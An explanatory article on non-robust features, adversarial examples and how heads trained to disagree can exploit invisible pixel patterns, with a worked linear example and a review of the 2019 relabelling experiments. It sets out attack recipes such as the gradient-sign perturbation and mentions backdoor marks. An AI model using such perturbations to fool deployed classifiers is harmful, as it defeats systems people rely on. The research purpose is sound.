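# Non-robust and adversarial features as cheap routes to ensemble disagreement

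## Why models are trained to disagree, and what a non-robust feature is

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones. The labels do not always determine what it should learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels whose training pictures show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that uses only the background both label all of these pictures correctly. They disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, which the animal classifier labels "cow" and the background classifier labels "camel". A person can resolve the ambiguity by labelling that one picture.

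The labelled training pictures are the source data, and unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work are the target data. Animal and background are both concepts, distinctions that a person could recognise and name, and here they coincide in every source picture. Researchers call this a complete spurious correlation, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines as a correlation between the concepts of exactly 1 in the source data and less than 1 in the target data. Collecting more source pictures of the same kind does not help, because the animal and background would coincide in those too. The target data can help, depending on the mix rate, which is the share of target pictures on which the concepts give different answers. At a mix rate of 10%, one target picture in ten shows a cow on sand or a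 camel on grass.

Lee and colleagues cite a medical example of this problem, a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises error on the labelled data and produces a single classifier. That classifier usually relies on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn and ignores the rest, a tendency called simplicity bias. Training an ensemble, meaning several models for the same task, is not enough to fix this. Lee and colleagues point out that each member has the same bias, so an ensemble of ten may contain ten classifiers that all rely on the background. The members are therefore trained to fit the source labels and to disagree on other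 data. They may be separate networks or heads, which are output layers that share a network but make their own predictions. If animal and background were the only two ways to fit the labels, heads that had to disagree would have to use one each.

A person can then choose between them. The usual procedure is to rank the target pictures by how much the heads disagree and ask someone to label the top few. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried something similar with a tank detector at the company Aligned AI. Their source pictures showed tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and an ordinary classifier learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm produced a second hypothesis, and a viewer needed only the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most to tell which one tracked tanks. The researchers published no technical details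 with the demonstration.

The underlying idea predates this work. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a "region of uncertainty", the set of inputs on which two models of the same class can disagree while agreeing on all the labelled data. The definition doesn't require that a person be able to see what the models disagree about.

### Ambiguous inputs and new inputs

A cow in the desert is ambiguous because both concepts apply to it and give opposite answers. A cow on grass in moonlight may look unlike anything in the source data, but it isn't ambiguous, because both concepts give "cow". An aeroplane is even less like the source data, and neither label fits it.

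Aligned AI draws the distinction in a note on a benchmark of smiling and unsmiling faces with HAPPY or SAD written across them. When a system requests a label for an unfamiliar picture, it gets information about that picture. When it requests one for a smiling face marked SAD, the label also shows whether it was meant to classify faces or text, which makes better use of the person's time.

Uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that shares some feature separating cats from dogs. They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The networks were highly uncertain about pictures showing objects from more than one category, even though these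 came from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores barely separated these pictures from ones outside the distribution, reaching about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

They argue that ensembles do not fix this, because the plausible models converge as the training data grow, and their disagreement fades even though foreign inputs are still just as foreign. This argument is weaker against using disagreement to detect ambiguity. When a spurious correlation is complete, more source data does not rule out either reading, so disagreement between a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background is still a sensible sign that a picture is ambiguous, but problems arise when the heads disagree about something else.

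### Perturbations, gradients and the data manifold

The "something else" comes from research on attacks. A perturbation is a small change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, and researchers limit its size with a bound written ε. The most common limit, called the ℓ∞ or max-norm bound, lets any number of pixel values change, each by at most ε. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard value of 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

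If a model misclassifies the perturbed input, that input is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Their recipe uses the input gradient, the direction in input space in which a model's output or loss changes fastest. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) It shifts every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

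η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the picture and y its label.

Thousands of invisible changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·m·n. The bound ε doesn't depend on the size of the picture, so this change grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its effects on the total tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them.

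Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model fools another, even if the second has a different design and learned from different pictures. An ensemble whose members share weaknesses therefore offers little protection, so people who build defences want the members to differ.

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and natural pictures fill only a small part of input space, called the data manifold. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) make the usual assumption that this manifold has far fewer dimensions than a picture has pixel values. An off-manifold direction is a change that rarely occurs in natural data, such as a change to a few isolated pixels. Two models can respond quite differently to such changes and still give the same answer on every natural photograph.

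### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned these observations into definitions for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. For example, f could measure how furry the picture looks. E is the average over the data.

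- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. On average its sign goes with the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. An opponent who picks the worst δ for each picture still cannot destroy the link to the label. (Strictly, the definition uses an infimum.)
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the condition for usefulness, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

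Suppose an allowed perturbation can shift any feature's value by 0.3 against the label. A feature with E[y·f(x)] = 0.8 drops to 0.5 under attack and counts as robust. A feature with E[y·f(x)] = 0.2 also helps predict the label on unperturbed images, but it drops to −0.1 under attack. It is non-robust because it then indicates the wrong label on average.

Ordinary training uses only unperturbed images. In the simple loss that Ilyas and colleagues define, a feature's weight depends on its correlation with the label, regardless of whether a person could see the feature. They also use this to explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between models. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools both.

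Recent evidence indicates that non-robust features carry real information. Mouton and colleagues trained networks on medical images constructed so that only non-robust features correlated with the labels. On tissue slides, these networks reached 59% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. In detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, they reached 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

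In the same study, blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions cut ordinary networks' accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 25%. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand perturbations and so discourages non-robust features. Networks trained this way started lower, at 76%, but fell only to 46%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' larger drop to non-robust features, though they used small images and artificial corruptions. If they are right, these features fit the source data well but mislead the model in a new setting, which makes them well suited to an objective that rewards agreement on the source data and disagreement on the target data.

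Non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that exploit them from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use any predictive feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They also concede that their definition admits a hybrid, a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one, but argue that their experiments rule this out as the explanation for their results. The hybrid remains possible for heads trained to disagree. A head could combine the animal's robust features with a faint, meaningless pattern and keep its accuracy on the source data.

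### Three places to measure disagreement

Some methods compare models' input gradients. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises an ensemble defence that includes the cosine similarity between each pair of models' gradients in the loss, on the hypothesis that models whose gradients point the same way share more adversarial examples. Teney and colleagues, who want alternative readings of the data, penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel or opposite. When the gradients are at right angles, tiny random changes to the picture move the two outputs independently. But most of these changes take the picture off the data manifold.

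Other methods use perturbed inputs. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* also describes a defence that uses adversarial training to make the members' non-robust features more diverse. This helps a defender, because if each model has a different invisible weakness, one attack won't fool them all. But a second invisible weakness doesn't help someone who wants a model that recognises the animal instead of relying on the background.

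The remaining option is to compare predictions on unlabelled target inputs, as both Lee and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues do. These inputs are real pictures, so the comparison stays on the manifold, but it still does not reveal which features the heads use. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a head and its "adversary", which rely on the same features but give opposite answers on every target picture.

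### What brittle disagreement does to an ambiguity detector

Disagreement is brittle if an imperceptible perturbation can create or remove it. Brittle disagreement causes two problems for an ambiguity detector, which finds the inputs on which its heads disagree and asks a person about them.

Disagreement over a non-robust feature sends people questions whose answers don't help identify the task. Suppose both heads rely on the background, and one also uses a faint pixel pattern that changes its answer on certain pictures. The picture they disagree on most may then show an ordinary cow on ordinary grass. The person correctly answers "cow", which marks one head as wrong but doesn't show whether the task concerns animals or backgrounds, because "cow" is the right answer under both. Settles recounts a somewhat similar problem from 1992, when Baum and Lang had people label images that a handwriting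 classifier had generated as its own queries, and many contained no recognisable symbol. If queries are drawn from real data, the person can always name the animal, but still can't see the difference that prompted the question.

Brittle disagreement can also satisfy the objective before the heads find the second concept. Training pushes the heads apart only until they satisfy the disagreement term, and any easily learned difference will do. Teney and colleagues argue from geometry that models can meet an independence condition on input gradients in off-manifold directions while giving identical predictions on every natural input, and they add a penalty to guard against this. Daniels and colleagues, whose method uses target predictions, list as a limitation that hypotheses may disagree based on unrelated features while still performing well on the source data, but they do not measure how often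 this happens. When it does, the detector holds two background classifiers that differ in some invisible detail, and it can accept the cow in the desert as a camel without referring the image to a person.

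## A worked example: two heads that differ only by an invisible signal

Two classifiers that both rely on the background can meet a disagreement objective almost perfectly. The example here shows how, using simple arithmetic and invented round numbers.

This example describes each picture with two numbers, c and u. The first, c, is visible: +1 for a grass background and −1 for sand. The second, u, is the strength of a pattern too faint to see, such as the trace a camera's sensor leaves in its photographs. In the source data, c always equals the label y (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel), and u = 0 because the camera leaves no trace. The target photographs come from two other cameras with opposite traces. In these photographs, u is +0.1 or −0.1, equally often and independently of c, and grass and sand are equally common.

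Each head is a linear model that answers "cow" if its output is positive:

- Head 1: 2c
- Head 2: 2c + 40u

On the source data 40u is zero, so both heads output +2 for every cow and −2 for every camel. Their training losses are identical, and more source data would not separate them. The target data contain four equally common cases:

| Background c | Trace u | Head 1 | Head 2 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
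| +1 | +0.1 | +2 | +6 | yes |
| +1 | −0.1 | +2 | −2 | no |
| −1 | +0.1 | −2 | +2 | no |
| −1 | −0.1 | −2 | −6 | yes |

The heads disagree on half the target pictures. Head 1's answer depends only on c, while Head 2's depends only on the sign of u, because 40u is always ±4 and outweighs 2c. Since c and u are independent, the two answers are also independent.

This nearly satisfies a loss that penalises dependence between target predictions, like the one Lee and colleagues use. They measure dependence by mutual information, which is zero for independent predictions. Here it is 0.004, computed from the heads' probabilities under the logistic function, compared with 0.18 for two copies of head 1. It isn't exactly zero because c still affects how confident head 2 is.

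The input gradients are (2, 0) and (2, 40), and the cosine of the angle between them is 4/(2·√1604), or about 0.05. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, score independence by the squared cosine, which is 0.0025 here. The heads 2c + 2u and 2c − 2u show that a low score is even easier to get than the table suggests. Their gradients are perpendicular and they have no weight above 2, yet they give the same answer on every source and target picture.

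On a grass picture with u = −0.1, head 1 outputs +2 and head 2 outputs −2. Raising u by just over 0.05 makes head 2's output positive and removes the disagreement. A change of the same size can also create a disagreement. On a source picture of a cow, lowering u from 0 to just below −0.05 makes head 2 predict "camel" while head 1 still predicts "cow".

### The cost of using the faint signal

Suppose the pictures also show the animal, encoded as s = ±1. In the source data s equals the label, and in the target data it is independent of c. A head that computes 2·s fits the source labels and disagrees with head 1 on half the target pictures. Its independence score is nearly the same as head 2's, but it needs a weight of only 2, compared with 40 for head 2.

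That difference matters under weight decay (L2 regularisation), which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The sum is 4 for the animal head and 1,604 for head 2. With a coefficient of 0.0001, which Ross and colleagues used on real data, the penalties are 0.0004 and 0.16. If the dependence and weight terms count equally, head 2's penalty nearly cancels the 0.18 reduction it gets from the faint signal, while the animal head's penalty is negligible. Weight decay therefore favours the concept when one is available.

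Without a disagreement term, training would not increase the weight on u, because u does not vary in the source data and so the labels do not affect its weight. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse this situation for small networks whose training data lie in a linear subspace. Weights on the missing directions stay at their random starting values. If the input space has enough dimensions, these weights make the network sensitive to small perturbations outside the subspace, and the same perturbation direction works for every input. Smaller starting weights reduce the sensitivity, and so does weight decay, which shrinks these weights by a constant factor at every step. Training for disagreement instead increases the weight on u, because u varies in the target data and a large weight on it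 lowers the loss.

Real pictures can have many such directions. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Their proof doesn't cover data on curved manifolds, and they leave that case as an open problem.

### Spreading the signal over many pixels

A weight of 40 looks expensive because u is a single number. A camera trace would affect thousands of pixels, so let k pixels each carry a signal of ±0.01, all with the same sign in any one picture. Give each of them the weight a. To have the same effect as before, their combined contribution k·a·0.01 must equal 4, so a = 400/k. The norm of these weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, is

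a·√k = 4/(0.01·√k)

This is 20 for k = 400 and 4 for k = 10,000. The pattern gets no stronger in any pixel. On the 255-step scale of an 8-bit image, 0.01 is about two and a half steps. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such images discard detail finer than one step, which limits how faint the signal can be in each pixel, but this signal is above that limit.

| Signal the second head adds or uses | Weight norm on the signal | Change per coordinate that removes a disagreement | Total length of that change |
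|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, 1 coordinate of size 0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Faint, 400 coordinates of size 0.01 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Faint, 10,000 coordinates of size 0.01 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Animal, 1 coordinate of size 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 10,000 the weight penalty for the whole head is 0.002, too small to matter. Suppose the mix rate is 10%, so that animal and background indicate the same label on nine target pictures in ten. An animal head's predictions then depend heavily on head 1's, with a mutual information of 0.11, and adding the weight penalty hardly changes that figure. The faint head's mutual information and weight penalty add up to about 0.006, so an optimiser that minimises this sum should choose the invisible pattern even though the animal is available.

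The argument from dimension has a well-known weakness. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that a picture's ordinary signal also grows as the picture gains pixels. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 pixels to 200×200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them were about equally visible, although the larger pictures had over fifty times as many pixels.

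The objection applies to the example too. If the animal also covered k pixels at full strength, the weight norm needed to detect it would fall to 2/√k, and the faint signal would need a norm 200 times as large at every k. So more pixels help the faint pattern relative to the concept only when the pattern covers more of the picture than the concept does, which is plausible for a camera trace and a distant cow. But even if the ratio stays fixed, both norms shrink as k grows, so a fixed weight-decay coefficient does less to stop the head from using the faint pattern.

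In deep networks, the evidence suggests that higher input dimension makes a network easier to fool. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks on each size. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels for photographs of food, and more than twentyfold for identifying which AI generator had made a picture. These are squared changes, so the typical change to a pixel fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

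### Two kinds of cheap direction

The trace u carries no information about the label, because it is constant in the source data and unrelated to either concept in the target data. Head 2 gets all its accuracy from c and uses u only to disagree.

A faint pattern can also predict the label. Let v be another faint coordinate, equal to 0.1·y in the source data and ±0.1 at random in the target data. A head that computes 20v outputs ±2 and fits the source labels perfectly without using any visible feature. It needs only half the weight of head 2's faint term because it has no background signal to outweigh. If the pattern is spread over 10,000 pixels, with a size of 0.01 in each, the head's weight norm is 2, the same as the animal head's, so weight decay does not favor the animal concept.

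Using v helps a head predict the source labels, so ordinary training may already pick up v, and someone who studies the source data closely could find it. Nothing in the source data reveals that u will matter. Removing every faint predictive pattern from the source pictures would therefore stop the head that uses v but would not affect head 2.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built both kinds in linear models that separate trucks from frogs. Goh made the predictive kind by summing many fragile features, each nearly useless alone, with signs chosen so that their weak correlations with the label added up. The other kind is the hybrid that Ilyas and colleagues concede their definition admits, and head 2 is such a hybrid. Scaled to variance 1 on the source data, head 2 becomes c + 20u. Its correlation with the label is 1, and a perturbation of length ε lowers this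 to about 1 − 20ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.05. At that size head 2 counts as non-robust, while c alone still has a correlation of 0.95.

Real networks also have sensitive directions that are specific to one model. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would make one CIFAR-10 network give a chosen wrong answer while ten others, trained the same way from different random starts, still gave the right one. The perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and produced the same wrong answer on a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. A standard attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. An invisible change could therefore separate one network from the rest on almost any picture, even though nobody had trained them to disagree.

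Such directions can exist without a fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once the network had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

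### The smallest-perturbation test

The example suggests testing for brittle disagreement by finding the smallest perturbation that makes two disagreeing heads agree on a target picture, then comparing it with the change that a real concept would need. For the single trace u, a change of 0.05 is enough. If head 1 is paired with the animal head, either c or s must move by 1, which means changing the background halfway from grass to sand or the animal halfway from cow to camel.

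For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has a length equal to the size of the model's output divided by the norm of its weights, as Tanay and Griffin explain in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018). The boundary is therefore close to the input when the weights are large and the output is modest, and weight decay moves the boundary farther away.

In the table above, the total length of the change grows as the weight norm falls, and their product is always 2. At k = 10,000, each pixel changes by only 0.005, little more than one step of an 8-bit image, but the total length is 0.5, half the length needed for the animal. Total length could therefore make a tiny change look substantial, so the test should use the largest change to any pixel, or some other measure that tracks what a person can see.

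Applying the test to deep networks is harder because a network that recognises the concept can also be fragile. In the food experiment at 400×400 pixels, the most robust network without any defence, a ResNet-50, needed a typical change of only about a third of an 8-bit step per pixel value, by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measure. Adversarial training raised this to about two steps. So even if one head recognises animals and another recognises backgrounds, a tiny perturbation may make them agree. The size of that perturbation is more informative when compared with a baseline, such as the perturbation needed to change each head's answer separately, or the same test on adversarially trained heads. When the smallest perturbation found is large, a better attack might still find a smaller one.

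Weight norms are a less reliable guide in deep networks too. Suppose the faint signal passes through two layers that each multiply it by the same amount. A total gain of 40 then needs a gain of only √40, about 6.3, in each layer, so the sum of squared weights is 80 instead of 1,600. The sum for the animal stays at 4, so the faint signal's sum is now 20 times as large instead of 400 times. Tanay and Griffin found that strong weight decay made a small digit-recognition network harder to fool, but in their experience it helped less as models became more non-linear.

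The linear example also fixes the heads' weights by hand, whereas a deep network learns what to extract from the picture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave models two predictive features and made one of them larger or repeated it more often in the input. Linear models showed little bias towards the amplified feature. Networks with a single layer of non-linear units were biased towards it, sometimes even when it predicted the label less well, and the bias grew with depth. This bias could lead a deep network to favour a large, visible animal over a faint trace. But repetition matters as well as strength, and a trace of 0.01 repeated over 10,000 pixels has the same overall magnitude as one coordinate of size 1. Experiments would be needed to find out which feature a deep network would use.

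## Can invisible patterns predict labels? The 2019 relabelling experiments

In the worked example, the faint coordinate v let a head fit the source labels without using any visible feature. A head can do the same with real photographs only if faint patterns in unaltered photographs predict their labels. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns in CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten categories, including dogs, frogs, horses and ships. They altered the training images to control which features went with the labels, and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. They measured accuracy on the original test images, where random guessing gets 10%.

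The experiments bounded perturbations by total length, not by the largest change to any pixel. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two intensity levels in an 8-bit image.

### Datasets that keep one kind of feature

To build a "robust dataset", Ilyas and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, say of a dog, they recorded the activations in the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer. They then took another training picture at random, perhaps of a ship, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to bring its activations close to the dog's. They added the result to the new dataset with the label "dog". Because they chose the ship at random, what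 remained of it could not help predict the label, so only the features that the adversarially trained network used should still predict it.

The "non-robust dataset" comes from the same steps with an ordinarily trained network. Its pictures still look like the ones they started from, so a person sees a ship labelled "dog". (DVERGE, a defence for ensembles, later made training pictures in a similar way.)

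| Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on pictures that look mislabelled did slightly better on ordinary test pictures than the one trained on the robust dataset, but it lost almost all of its accuracy under attack. The network trained on the robust dataset withstood nearly half of the weaker attacks, although it never saw perturbed pictures in training. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the altered pictures were not just a way of copying the original network's weights.

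The matching procedure doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, so the 87.7% figure alone doesn't prove that the useful patterns are invisible.

### Relabelling the perturbed pictures

The relabelling experiment adds that limit. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Assign each training picture a target category, and perturb the picture, within the bound of 0.5, so that the network answers with the target.
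3. Store the perturbed picture with the target as its label.
4. Train a new network on the stored pictures and test it on the original test set.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, a network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly.

When step 2 perturbs a picture of a dog towards "frog", the visible dog doesn't help predict the label, because dogs in this set carry all ten labels about equally often. But the faint pattern that made the first network classify the picture as a frog does predict the label, so the new network learns to associate that pattern with frogs. The first network had learned the pattern from real photographs of frogs. Test pictures of frogs contain it too, so the new network labels many of them correctly. If the perturbation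 had only exploited a quirk of the first network, real frogs would not show the pattern, and the new network would have learned nothing useful from it.

In a harder version, the target was always the next category in the list, so every dog became "frog" and every frog became "horse". The visible animal then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would mislabel every test picture. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label for 16.2%.

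This second dataset has a complete spurious correlation between a visible concept and an invisible pattern, and a mix rate of 100% on the test pictures. Models trained in the ordinary way, without a disagreement term, followed the invisible pattern more often than the visible concept. The comparison favours the pattern, though, because the attack had made it stronger than it would be in an unaltered photograph.

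As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also made both datasets with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under small perturbations, which should leave little useful invisible signal. A network trained on the fixed-target version gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%, as expected if it had learned the visible animals. The main result also held for larger photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, with accuracies of 87.9% for random targets and 64.4% for fixed ones.

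Ilyas and colleagues do not report adversarial accuracy for networks trained on relabelled pictures. Mouton and colleagues, who used the random-target recipe for their medical images, found that it was 0% on all five of their datasets when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Blur, noise and similar corruptions reduced these networks' accuracy to slightly better than guessing on four of the datasets, and only the pneumonia detector still did well.

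### Leaks, wrong labels and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on the experiments, with the original team's replies. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier using only ten features known to withstand small perturbations. It reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target set and 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-target set. Visible features therefore explain part of the 63.3%, perhaps a larger part than a linear classifier can detect, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7%.

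In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the difference between random and swapped labels using a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation can move this feature by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero. Pushing each picture towards its assigned label raises that to 0.1, which is enough for a network to learn from. If cats and dogs swap labels instead, the agreement starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so what the network learns from the feature is still wrong for test pictures.

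*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can generalise from a completely mislabelled training set of unaltered pictures. Wallace regards the relabelling result as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and Engstrom and colleagues largely agree. If a model labels a horse "frog" because the background is green, a new network can learn from that error that green goes with frogs, which is often true. Learning from wrong labels therefore doesn't require invisible features. The case for invisible features depends on the perturbations being small and the targets being fixed, so that a network relying on visible features would tend to predict the wrong class.

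Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with perturbations that fool one network but rarely fool others. The new network classified 2.5% of the test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label on 75.9%. It had learned from the visible objects and gained nothing from these adversarial bugs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* confirms both findings. With ordinary perturbations, networks trained on the relabelled pictures reached 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With perturbations like Nakkiran's, they reached 11.3% and 7.8%. Perturbations like Nakkiran's were also more fragile, as slightly cropping, flipping, rotating or recolouring the picture restored the original answer in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary perturbations.

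For heads trained to disagree, a bug can serve as the trace u in the worked example, and a useful non-robust feature can serve as v.

How much a network relies on the invisible pattern rather than the visible one seems to depend on the details of the experiment. When Nakkiran used an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one.

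### What separately trained networks share

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer between models because the models share non-robust features. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. Some designs learned more from these pictures, scoring higher on the ordinary test set. Attacks made for ResNet-50 also transferred more often to normally trained networks of the higher-scoring designs. A design that readily learns ResNet-50's faint patterns from the perturbed pictures probably learns similar ones from the originals.

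Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier noticed that when several models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often assign it to the same wrong category. This fits the account above, because unrelated flaws would be unlikely to produce that agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the models all resembling the linear classifier one would get from the same training data.

Ilyas and colleagues compared network designs one at a time, but *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* runs a more direct test on an ensemble. It attacks one CIFAR-10 network and measures how far each successful perturbation shifts the average prediction of four others, trained identically from different random starts. It counts a shift as small if it is less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary pictures from the two categories.

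| Largest change per pixel | Successful attacks that barely shifted the other four networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At 8/255, nearly every successful attack also shifted the rest of the ensemble. This supports the view that members of a plain ensemble share useful non-robust features, and will keep sharing them unless an objective makes them differ. At 1/255, most successful attacks exploited something closer to a flaw specific to one member. An objective that rewards disagreement could therefore use these individual flaws or divide the shared features between the members. Neither study trained networks to disagree, so the results don't show which would happen.

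The private flaws may be easier to remove. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. In the same experiments, it cut the share of private attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average change per pixel needed to manipulate the shared features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

### Patterns that depend on how a network learns

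Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a pattern that helps only one kind of training should count as a useful feature. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label. The mark predicts the label without revealing anything about the object.

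To test the idea, they built robust and non-robust datasets with the matching procedure and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the networks learned without labels by recognising altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

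Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between different model designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. An ensemble that mixes training methods may therefore start with fewer shared weaknesses. The objection is less reassuring for heads that learn from the same labels, because non-robust features remain useful in that kind of training.

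Li and colleagues also found that the robust dataset protects networks less than the original results suggest. Ordinary training on a robust dataset gave an adversarial accuracy of only about 12% under a stronger set of attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training on the original pictures gave 61.6%.

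The same paper offers an explanation. Applying the matching procedure to a network trained on the robust dataset produced pictures that looked like those in the non-robust dataset. The network had apparently gone back to using fragile patterns, perhaps because visible features are made up of many fragile parts. If so, removing invisible patterns from the source pictures would not reliably stop heads from using them, and the training method would have to discourage them too.

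### Superposition and the dispute over causes

Researchers still disagree about why networks have so many sensitive directions. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on natural pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for "frog" by 0.5.

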